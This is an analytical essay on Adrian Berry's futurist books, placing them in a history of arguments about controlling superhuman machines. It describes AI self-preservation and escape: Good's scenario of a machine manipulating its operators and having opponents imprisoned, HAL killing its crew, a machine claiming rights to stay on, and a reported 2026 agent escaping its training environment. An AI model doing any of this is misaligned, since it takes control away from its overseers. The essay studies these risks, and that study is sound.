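# Adrian Berry on the Consequences and Dangers of Superhuman Machines

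## Adrian Berry and the question of machines smarter than people

Adrian Berry (1937–2016) was a British science journalist and an advocate of spaceflight who wrote popular books about the far future. Two of them bear on the old question of what would happen to people if they built machines cleverer than themselves. *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (1974) is about unstoppable progress and the settlement of space. *The Super-Intelligent Machine* (1983) is about the benefits, dangers and control of superhuman machines, meaning machines that outperform the most capable people across intellectual work in general. A program that beats every chess champion but can do nothing else is not superhuman in this sense. Together, the two books raise the question of whether Berry's confidence in progress and in space made him less worried about the machines.

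### Berry's career and books

Berry came to the subject as a reporter. He was a correspondent for *Time* magazine in New York from 1965 to 1967 and also worked on the science staff of London's *Daily Telegraph*, according to the reference entry *Berry, Adrian M*. He was the *Telegraph*'s science correspondent from 1977 to 1996 and then its consulting editor for science, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berry, Adrian*. He became a fellow of the Royal Astronomical Society in 1973 and a senior fellow of the British Interplanetary Society, which promotes space travel, in 1986.

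In Sciencebase's *Hand it to Adrian Berry RIP*, a younger science writer recalls explaining chirality, the property of molecules that come in left-handed and right-handed forms, over dinner at a conference. Berry stopped him to ask what the word meant, heard "handedness", and told him to use that instead. Berry's books also explain other people's science to newspaper readers, but they argue for things as well. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls *The Iron Sun* lively "if not altogether rigorous".

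Between 1974 and 1986 he published eight books:

| Year | Book | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | *The Next Ten Thousand Years* | Space: unstoppable progress and the settlement of space |
| 1977 | *The Iron Sun* | Space: black holes as possible short cuts for travel between the stars |
| 1980 | *From Apes to Astronauts* | Collection, mostly on physics and speculative technology |
| 1982 | *Koyama's Diamond* | Novel about political intrigue in a far-future planetary system |
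| 1983 | *The Super-Intelligent Machine* | Computers: benefits, dangers and control |
| 1983 | *High Skies and Yellow Rain* | Collection from the *Telegraph*'s own press |
| 1984 | *Labyrinth of Lies* | Novel, in the same setting as *Koyama's Diamond* |
| 1986 | *Ice with Your Evolution* | Collection of scientific essays on a variety of themes |

Some of these dates are uncertain, as *Berry, Adrian M* dates *From Apes to Astronauts* and the two novels a year or two later. The book on computers is short. Its Open Library catalogue record, *The super-intelligent machine* (1983), lists 182 pages, including five of bibliography, and classifies it under computing. Berry's interest in space lasted longer, and he was still arguing for human travel to the stars in *The Giant Leap* (1999). Luke Muehlhauser does not mention Berry in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), his admittedly incomplete timeline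 of new arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk up to 1993.

### The argument before Berry

People worried about machines overtaking them before computers existed. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants" and called for all of them to be destroyed. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said with Butler's novel *Erewhon* in mind that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should then "expect the machines to take control".

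Butler extrapolated from the fact that machinery was improving much faster than animals or plants, and called the outcome simply a question of time. The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to describing a mechanism in 1949 lectures, which Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that an automaton below some critical level of complexity can build only automata simpler than itself. An automaton above that level can build more complex ones, which can build still more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive".

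The statistician I. J. Good turned this into an argument about intelligence, and had a version of it by 1959. He gave talks on artificial intelligence in October 1962 and January 1963, then reworked them into a paper. The first draft dates from April 1963 and a lightly amended one from May 1964 (flyingpenguin, *Good 1964*). Later writers quote the resulting paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

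Good's short argument starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" includes designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity, so Good didn't need a separate argument that an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people.

Good then claimed that such a machine could design a better one. He gave this only half a sentence, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. If the first ultraintelligent machine, M1, is the best machine people could design, and M1 is a better designer than they are, then it should be able to design a machine, M2, that is better than M1. M2 is in turn a better designer than M1, so it can design M3, and so on. People would no longer be doing the design work once M1 was running. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human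 intelligence far behind.

He thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". I think his premises give somewhat less than that.

They support a sequence in which each machine improves on the last, but they do not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose M2 is better than M1 by one unit, M3 better than M2 by half a unit, M4 better than M3 by a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, but none is ever more than two units better than M1. An explosion also requires that the gains stay large, or at least do not shrink this fast, and that each generation does not take ever longer to build. Whether that holds depends on how hard machine design becomes at high levels of ability, which cannot be settled by definition.

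Despite this gap, people would have to worry about controlling M1 even if it never designed a successor, because by definition it already far surpasses everyone. Good also assumed more than was necessary. A machine only a little better than the best human designers, superhuman but not yet ultraintelligent, would be enough to start the sequence.

Good's best-known conclusion from the intelligence explosion was that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is easily lost in quotation. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the whole sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* cuts it off just before the condition.

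Good's condition is also strange because people would depend on the machine's willingness to tell them how to control it, instead of designing the controls themselves. This makes some sense given what he expected of the later machines, since people who cannot guess how a machine works are badly placed to design its restraints. He guessed that the first one would use vast artificial neural circuitry, with a great many parts working at once, and that a theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. But ultraintelligent machines would design its successors, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

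If Good was right about both his opening sentence and his condition, people cannot safely do without the machine, and they cannot safely have it unless it is docile. Even with that condition, he wanted one built early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, though nobody did. In 1974, the year of Berry's first book on the future, Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or the machine may take over and make the human race redundant.

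### Controllable and benign

"Docile" covers two properties that are worth distinguishing. A machine is controllable if people can direct it, correct it or switch it off, whatever it would do if left alone. It is benign if it would not harm people even if they could not control it.

Butler's letter describes machines that are benign but not controllable. He expected people to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he expected the machines to "treat us kindly", as owners on the whole treat their animals. But a horse cannot overrule its owner, however good the owner is. By contrast, a machine that would injure everyone near it if left running but always stops when somebody presses the button is controllable, though not benign.

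Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly but called for war on them anyway, so the letter suggests that he objected to servitude rather than cruelty. He expected kindness because the machines would need people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them, and would be foolish to ruin the species they depended on. He allowed that this might change if machines ever developed reproductive organs of their own. Good's argument describes something close to that change. Once machines design their successors and other machines build them, they no longer depend on people, and Butler's reason for expecting them to be benign no longer holds.

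The obvious safeguard is the power switch, but Good argued in 1970 that it might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and pick older men with no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed or, if necessary, imprisoned. It could do all this by giving advice, which people would take because it was usually good. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. This shifts the emphasis from keeping the machine controllable to making sure it is benign. In 1959 he had similarly written that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.

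Another safeguard is to restrict what the machine knows. Cade, a writer whom Muehlhauser also quotes, argued in 1966 that a government that built a superhuman machine would want its help with major decisions. Withholding information would make the advice worse, but sharing everything would in effect hand the country over to the machine. Cade did not think governments could simply decline, because a nation led by such an intelligence would soon dominate those that had none. The argument assumes that the machine's advice would be that much better and that rivals could not agree on limits. If both assumptions hold, governments would be under pressure to give up control whether or not anyone had shown that the machine was benign.

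In 1982, a year before *The Super-Intelligent Machine* came out, Good returned to the problem of what a benign machine should aim at. He observed that philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, so one approach might be to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. This proposal has the same weakness as his 1965 condition, because people would have to rely on the machine's answers before they knew whether it was benign.

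## The Next Ten Thousand Years (1974): unstoppable progress and the settlement of space

*The Next Ten Thousand Years* was a bestseller, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Berry explains in it how people could find enough energy, material and room to keep growing, first on Earth and then beyond it. Six readers discuss the book on its Goodreads page, and one copied out a long passage from the last chapter. None of the six mentions intelligent machines, so it is unclear whether Berry discussed them, but his plans for space and his theory of progress are both relevant to the subject.

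### From scarcity to the stars

Berry begins with forecasts that the world will run out of energy and raw materials. The most famous was *The Limits to Growth*, published two years earlier by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had modelled the world's future for the Club of Rome. Seefried (2011), in *Towards The Limits to Growth?*, quotes its main scenario, in which growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if population, industry, pollution, food production and resource depletion carried on as they were. It is unclear whether Berry answered that book by name.

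According to one Goodreads reader, Berry replies that people can rely on fusion and plastics when oil and metal run out. The reader hints at a problem with this, since plastics come from oil. With enough fusion power, chemists could make plastics from carbon dioxide and water instead, but Berry's reply then depends entirely on fusion, which nobody had turned into a working power source in 1974.

The same reader noticed that Berry later cites scarcity as a reason to colonise the Moon. The two positions are compatible if he thought that Earth would run short of resources but the Solar System would not. In that case he has conceded the forecasters' point about Earth, and growth depends on people leaving it in time. He also expected a healthy space industry in vacuum tubes and cathode-ray monitors, presumably because space provides a free vacuum. None of the readers reports anything closer to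 the subject of computers. Early computers used vacuum tubes as switches, but engineers had moved on to transistors well before 1974.

Next comes terraforming, or altering another planet so that people can live on it. One reader reports that Berry preferred Venus to Mars because the thin Martian atmosphere would make the work very expensive. Venus has the opposite problem, a crushing atmosphere of almost pure carbon dioxide, and Berry proposed scattering algae into it to absorb the gas. The astronomer Carl Sagan had suggested much the same in 1961. The reader objects that photosynthesis needs water. Algae use up about one molecule of water for each molecule of carbon dioxide, but the atmosphere of Venus holds only roughly one for every 50,000. Removing all the carbon dioxide this way would take about a seventh as much water as Earth's oceans contain.

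After that, Berry would take Jupiter apart to build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures around a star that captures most of its energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. Pulling all of Jupiter's matter apart against its gravity takes about 2 × 10^36 joules, which is the Sun's entire output for 170 years. Rocky planets are far easier to take apart, requiring a minimum of only days of the Sun's output, according to aleph.se's *What kinds of grand futures are there?*. The post argues that people could build a whole shell in about 40 years.

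The speed of light limits travel beyond the Solar System. Berry proposes getting round this limit by travelling through wormholes, hypothetical short cuts between distant parts of space. One reader found his description of them "pretty ropey".

### Why a Dyson sphere can look near

No government would plan such a project, yet it can look close to someone who thinks in millennia, because steady growth compounds. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Berry. In the 1970s people used about 8 terawatts (8 × 10^12 watts) of power. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, nearly 48 trillion times as much. Growing by a factor R at a yearly rate g takes ln R / ln(1 + g) years. A factor of 48 trillion is only about 45 doublings, and at 3% growth a year power use doubles every 23 years.

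| Power use equal to | Years at 3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 340 | 1,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,070 | 3,170 |
| Ten billion Suns | 1,840 | 5,480 |

If energy use grew by 3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output after little more than a tenth of Berry's ten thousand years. Even at 1%, they would need it in less than a third of the ten thousand years.

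The extrapolation breaks down in the last row. At 3% annual growth, power use rises from the output of one Sun to that of ten billion in under 800 years. Nothing slower than light can travel 800 light years in that time, and only some millions of stars lie within that distance. Growth would have to slow down unless Berry's wormholes worked. It could also slow earlier for other reasons, so compound growth alone isn't enough to predict when a Dyson sphere would be built. One Goodreads reader complains that Berry never makes much of a positive case for the limitless growth he needs.

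A Dyson sphere could also power computers. Robert Bradbury later proposed "Matrioshka brains", star-sized computers that would run on a star's energy. Berry's programme would supply that energy, whether or not he ever considered using it for computation.

### Baconian progress

Berry did not think of growth as something people might decide against. In his last chapter he credits the philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626) with giving new force to a long trend towards mechanisation, and he claims that no opposition can stop it for good. The argument of the passage copied out on Goodreads runs roughly as follows:

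1. Mechanisation has increased over the long run, and Bacon's philosophy sped it up.
2. Two important rulers of the twentieth century rebelled against that philosophy, and both failed. Hitler drove out genuine scientists. Mao changed his policy when he saw it ruining China.
3. Whatever defeated them will defeat every future rebel, of any ideology and with any weapons.
4. Therefore the Baconian scheme "can be delayed, but it cannot be stopped".

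Two cases are weak evidence for a law of history, and neither fits well. Hitler expelled physicists, but his engineers built jet fighters and ballistic missiles, so he hardly opposed mechanisation. Mao was still in power when the book came out, and Chinese scientists had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, during the Cultural Revolution. Both regimes also had many other reasons to fail.

A reviewer in The Spectator (1975) complained about optimists in general, who often argue that at any time in the past few centuries it would have been right to predict that society would survive another year, and that the future will probably resemble the past. That record is weak evidence about a danger that has never arisen before, as a superhuman machine would be.

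Berry's argument would be stronger if it relied on a mechanism instead of the examples of Hitler and Mao, and the end of the passage suggests one. He warns that people who challenge Bacon's law risk the answer that the Japanese warlords received at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan had not rejected science, but it lost to a country with a better weapon. On this reading, a state can give up a powerful technology, but rivals that keep it will overtake that state, which must then catch up or submit. Cade's 1966 argument that a nation led by a superhuman intelligence would soon dominate the others has the same form.

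According to one reader, Berry also argues in the closing chapter that his path of growth is so uniquely possible that the universe may be optimised for it. But the laws of nature allow stagnation and extinction just as readily as Dyson spheres.

Berry concedes more than he may have noticed by using the word "delayed". He sets no limit on how long a delay can last, so no pause, however long, could count against his law. A fifty-year ban would be consistent with it and short on a scale of ten thousand years, yet might give people enough time to learn how to control superhuman machines.

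### Limits that bind every rival

The rivalry argument also has a gap, because a state that gives up a technology falls behind only if its rivals keep it. An agreement that binds all of them would remove this disadvantage, but such agreements are hard to enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly kept developing the weapons.

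The leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, have argued both for inevitability and for limits. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defended building superintelligence, the industry's usual word for superhuman machines. One of the two reasons they gave in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* was that it would lead to a much better world. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they also held that stopping its development would be almost impossible, a view close to Baconian progress.

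On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman took a different view in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said they would rather never build it than surrender human control. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

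On the rivalry argument, restraint looks futile because a cautious laboratory falls behind. Altman and Brockman want shared rules for the same reason. They report that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". So a leading developer can hold back for a time, though Berry would presumably have called this a delay.

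Stopping for longer would take much more than the proposal contains. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it, or what would happen to one that did not. A pact among companies also would not bind a state that wanted to build its own systems, and Altman and Brockman themselves write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable ones. The proposal is evidence against the claim that nobody with a stake in the race would consider stopping, but it is much weaker evidence that rivals can keep to a limit once they have one.

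### Inevitable does not mean safe

If Berry was right and no agreement will hold, superhuman machines will come sooner or later, provided people can build them at all. But that doesn't make them controllable or benign. Rivals gain an advantage by building the more powerful machine first, not by taking time to find out whether people can switch it off, unless a machine that can't be switched off is also less useful. So rivalry, the best argument that these machines are inevitable, is if anything a reason to expect people to build them less carefully.

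Berry's own example is the atomic bomb, which came out of a wartime race. Winning that race did not protect the people of Hiroshima.

People may well be able to build such machines before they can control them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Alignment means making a system's aims match what people intend, and even success at that might not be enough for control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

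Good made the machine's docility a condition of his optimism. The copied passage contains no such condition, since Berry's law is about the advance of mechanisation and does not require that people remain in charge of it. One Goodreads reader calls the book a look at Earth's future rather than humanity's because Berry "has no problem contemplating the end of human life".

### Could space make the machines less dangerous?

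Berry might still have had grounds for confidence in the expansion itself. Settling space could affect the danger from machines in at least three ways. The ideas of settlement and growth are his, but none of the readers reports that he connected them with machines, so all three arguments are reconstructions.

One is that abundance leaves less to fight over. People's power use in the 1970s was about one part in 48 trillion of what the Sun gives off, so a machine with a Dyson sphere could leave them all of it while giving up almost nothing. But this protects people only if the machine has some reason to give up even that little. A complete shell inside Earth's orbit would put the planet in darkness unless the builders left a gap for sunlight, which would depend on whether they were benign. Abundance also doesn't last if demand keeps compounding, as the table implies. And a machine might come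 into conflict with people over something space doesn't supply, such as who gets to switch it off.

Dispersal offers a different kind of protection. If a disaster has a one in ten chance of destroying any given settlement, and the chances are independent, the chance of losing all three of three settlements is one in a thousand. This argument works well for asteroids and fairly well for nuclear war. Berry claimed that progress would survive "wholesale devastation", but in the copied passage he bases this on Bacon's law and doesn't mention colonies.

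But a hostile superhuman machine could follow people from one settlement to the next, so the risks to the settlements would not be independent. It would also travel more easily than people do, since it needs no air or food. If there is a one in twenty chance of a machine that can reach every settlement and intends to destroy them all, building more settlements does not reduce that chance. Distance would at least delay the machine, but Berry's wormholes would remove that delay because the machine could use them too.

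Settling space calls for capable machines, and the more people want to do there, the more reason they have to build machines that can act without them. A radio signal takes between about 35 and 52 minutes to reach Jupiter from Earth, so nobody on Earth could steer the equipment that took the planet apart. The equipment would have to cope with most problems on its own.

Equipment can be capable without being superhuman. A machine that mines ice and repairs itself need not understand politics or design better minds, and a large enough fleet of such specialists might do everything Berry wanted. But the machines would need to multiply to do it in a reasonable time, and the construction model on aleph.se starts with a small system that builds copies of itself. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to reproduce them, but machines that copied themselves at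 Jupiter would not need people for that.

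## The Super-Intelligent Machine (1983): benefits, dangers and control

Jonathan Cape, the London publisher of *The Next Ten Thousand Years*, released *The Super-Intelligent Machine: An Electronic Odyssey* in 1983. The text could not be obtained for this report, and no review from 1983 or 1984 was found. It is therefore unclear what Berry meant by a super-intelligent machine, when he expected one, what he hoped and feared from it, and whether he thought it controllable or benign. The same goes for his views in his *Telegraph* pieces on computers. Other people were debating these questions in print at about the same time, and any answer Berry gave has to be weighed against their arguments.

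Berry's son Jonathan, who became Britain's minister for AI, told Fraser (2024) that he must have read the book when he was about 11, and that his father was very keen on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the film, a spaceship's computer called HAL learns that two astronauts may disconnect it. It kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and locks the other, the last of the crew, outside. He gets back in through an emergency airlock and pulls out its memory. HAL is not benign, and it is controllable only because a man can still reach the hardware, after the rest of the crew are dead. Berry's liking for the film isn't evidence of his views on machines, but it does show that he knew a story about one that kills to avoid being switched off.

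### What would count as a thinking machine

Working programs were far less capable than HAL. Gilbert's *Visions of the Future*, a feature in the November 1984 issue of the home-computer magazine *Sinclair User*, reviewed four books on artificial intelligence. Gilbert liked Chris Naylor's *Build Your Own Expert System* best. One of Naylor's example programs forecasts the next day's weather. If it has rained all week, the program predicts more rain, and if the prediction is wrong, it adjusts the odds. A reader could run something like this on a Sinclair Spectrum, whose larger version had 48 kilobytes of memory, enough for about 8,000 words of text.

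The most ambitious of the four was *The Fifth Generation* by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. They expected the next generation of computers to reason from stored knowledge, with the advance coming more from software than hardware. Gilbert complained that their intelligent machine was only an enormous store of data that could present its contents in any form, which existing programs could already do. Feigenbaum and McCorduck feared that Japan would build such machines first and hold a monopoly. Berry had made the same argument about rivalry in his 1974 book, but about war rather than trade. The argument has no bearing on whether anyone could control the machines. Japan's government-backed project ran for about ten years and produced no such monopoly.

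Sir Clive Sinclair, whose company made the Spectrum, went much further in a speech that year. He predicted superintelligent life forms made of silicon and said that one could make a computer intelligent by "loading the proper software". Alexander Macphee, a systems analyst, answered him in the same issue of the magazine. The account of the speech below relies on quotations chosen by Macphee, who opposed Sinclair's view.

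Macphee thought the whole idea rested on confusing rule-following with understanding. He borrowed an argument from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a Chinese story and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions about the story, written in Chinese. He follows the rules to put together Chinese symbols that correctly answer the questions, and passes them out, but he understands none of it. On this argument, a computer also follows rules without understanding.

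The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules, so that the whole system was inside his head, and still not understand a word.

The danger from machines depends little on who is right about whether they understand. Good answers to questions about how to design a faster computer or win a war work even if nothing in the room understands them. If Searle's argument succeeds, it weakens the machine's claim to rights but does not reduce its power.

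Macphee also objected on practical grounds that expert systems and chess programs succeeded because their makers had strictly defined the problems and the conditions. That was fair in 1984 but has dated badly, since language models now produce prose, code and arguments on subjects that nobody defined for them in advance.

### The benefits, and who would get them

Sinclair promised that machines would do the work and people would live like the freemen of ancient Athens. The machines would also teach children and keep lonely old people company. Convicted criminals could choose to carry an implant linked to a computer.

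Macphee replied that hunger, poverty and war are not technological problems. The world could already grow enough food but lacked the will to distribute it. If so, a superhuman machine would tell people things they already knew. But technology can reduce the will a solution requires. Smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980, is an example. Governments had to cooperate, but a freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat and a cheap forked needle that anyone could learn to use made their task much easier. A machine that found many more such short cuts would be worth having even if it could not strengthen people's will to act.

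Jobs were the most sensitive subject, with more than three million people unemployed in Britain. Sinclair expected technology to remove "virtually all employment" but thought the resulting trouble would be temporary. Macphee asked who would then buy the goods, and with what money.

The economy need not collapse for lack of customers. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of businesses. Machines then double output to 200 and cut wages to 10. The country's income is still enough to buy everything it makes, but 190 of the 200 now goes to the owners. The workers are far poorer, although the country is twice as rich. Macphee's other question, about who would own the means of production, is therefore the one that matters. Sinclair's comparison with Athens works only if everybody owns some of the machines or receives a share of the income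 they produce.

The robot companion raises a different difficulty. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that talked with people about their state of mind. It mostly picked out keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. In the same feature as Macphee's article, Theo Wood reviewed Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which had just been published in Britain. Wood described Weizenbaum's horror when psychiatric specialists considered replacing human therapists with such programs.

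Weizenbaum's worry applies even to a benign machine that people can fully control, because there might still be jobs it ought not to have. ELIZA also weakens the case for optimism about control. If people will confide in a program that simple, a cleverer one may not need to outwit its operators to stay switched on, because they may not want to lose it.

### Servants cleverer than their masters

Sinclair offered his superintelligent machines to people as "menial slaves", and Macphee asked in what sense anyone could treat beings of such superior intelligence that way. He argued that if people had truly created intelligent life, it would presumably be entitled to what they regard as fundamental human rights, and ending it would raise the question of killing.

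His question also applies to control, where respecting a machine's rights could conflict with the need to switch it off. If Macphee is right about those rights, using the off switch may be homicide. People would hesitate to use it just when hesitating was most dangerous, and a machine that wanted to stay on would have a strong reason to argue that it was alive.

People can get such servants in two ways. One is to restrain a machine that would rather do something else. This is slavery in Macphee's sense, and it requires people to keep control of something that outthinks them. The other is to build a machine that wants to serve. Nobody has to restrain that machine, but its builders must get its wants right. If they fail, they will have a machine that needs restraint, possibly without knowing it.

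It is hard to say whether the willing servant is morally any better. Douglas Adams had joked about the problem in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), where diners meet an animal bred to want to be eaten and able to say so. One guest is appalled, and another points out that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Both have a point, since the willing servant suffers no frustration, but somebody designed its wishes for somebody else's convenience.

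Athens is also a worse precedent than Sinclair seems to have noticed. Macphee objected that not everyone there was a freeman and that the city's wars ruined it. Those wars also weakened the Athenians' hold on their slaves. According to the historian Thucydides, more than twenty thousand slaves deserted after the Spartans fortified Decelea, near Athens, in 413 BC. They could escape without being cleverer than their owners because an enemy of Athens was close enough to run to. A superhuman machine might well find an enemy of its owner to run to as well, since it would be valuable to its owner's rivals.

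Sinclair's machines would also reproduce themselves, which removes Butler's reason for expecting machines to be kind. As Macphee presents the speech, Sinclair gave no other reason to expect kindness.

Whoever controls a machine can misuse it, even if the machine itself stays under control. Macphee saw this danger in the proposal for criminals. Sinclair thought that giving offenders a choice answered the fear of an Orwellian society. Macphee replied that a state with such power might not offer the choice, and might widen its definition of an offender to include anyone who opposed it. He added that the authorities in Britain had already illegally surveilled people who were not criminals. Better safeguards on the machine would not prevent such abuse and could make it worse, because a perfectly obedient machine is the most useful kind to a government that wants to abuse it.

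### Joining the machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who was writing about the future of machines by 1978, had a more radical view of humanity's future. He expected computer hardware to improve exponentially until machines equalled people, and expected machines to leave people far behind soon afterwards. He thought people could keep up only by merging with the machines, for instance by moving their minds into them.

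Sinclair imagines a future in which people own the superior beings, whereas Moravec imagines people becoming them, which would end the division between master and slave. This might solve the control problem for those who merge with machines, because the machine's aims would be their own. Everyone else would still live alongside superhuman minds they could not control. Having once been human would not make these minds benign, since people with great power over others have often used it badly.

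Moravec's plan also assumes that a mind moved into a computer is still the same person. Macphee would have rejected this. He was distressed most that Sinclair's views reduced people to a particular kind of robot, and Moravec has to assume something close to that. If Moravec is right, though, Macphee's case for rights becomes much stronger, since some of the minds in machines would be people who used to have bodies.

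Merging with machines would also change the settlement of space, because a mind in a machine could travel to another star without a body to keep alive. At the end of the century, Berry still imagined people making the journey in human bodies.

### Berry's later books

Berry returned to the long-term future in *The Next 500 Years* (1995) and *The Giant Leap* (1999). Reviews of *The Giant Leap* describe him as still confident in expansion. According to BookPage (2001), the book's theme is the evolution of society and its inevitable move beyond the Earth.

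In 1974 Berry had expected Baconian progress to drive the move, but in *The Giant Leap* he credits private business. According to a review headed *Adrian Berry*, he predicts in the chapter "The Twilight of the State" that the internet and encryption will bring down governments and taxes, which are holding business back from a profitable future in space. Berry's proof was that this was already happening, and the reviewer answered that Marxists had once thought their future inevitable too. Roz Kaveney, whose review appears on AbeBooks, wrote that Berry's faith in private enterprise went against the evidence so far. The evidence has since shifted somewhat in his favour, as private companies now launch most of the world's satellites, though often with large government contracts.

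If Berry was right that governments would become too weak to collect taxes, superhuman machines would be harder to control. Such governments could hardly inspect laboratories or enforce a treaty, and the company that owned a machine would decide whether to switch it off. This follows from Berry's argument, but none of the reviewers mentions him applying his politics to machines, so he may not have drawn the conclusion himself.

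Computers play a small part in the reviews. Booklist's review, reproduced on AbeBooks, lists them among several topics, including the slowing of time at high speed and suspended animation. Kirkus Reviews (2001) mentions elaborate computer games to help the waking crew pass the time. This doesn't show that Berry had given up on superhuman machines, because reviewers pick out vivid details such as the games.

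Most of the difficulties in that review arise because the travellers are human. They need food, which Berry would make by recycling anything organic, even old tyres. They need room to exercise, and most of them would have to spend the voyage in suspended animation. A superhuman machine would need none of this and, by definition, would explore better. Anyone who expects such machines within the next few centuries has to explain why people would make the trip at all. People might go because they wanted to live there, which is a good reason, but it depends on people still deciding where the ships go.
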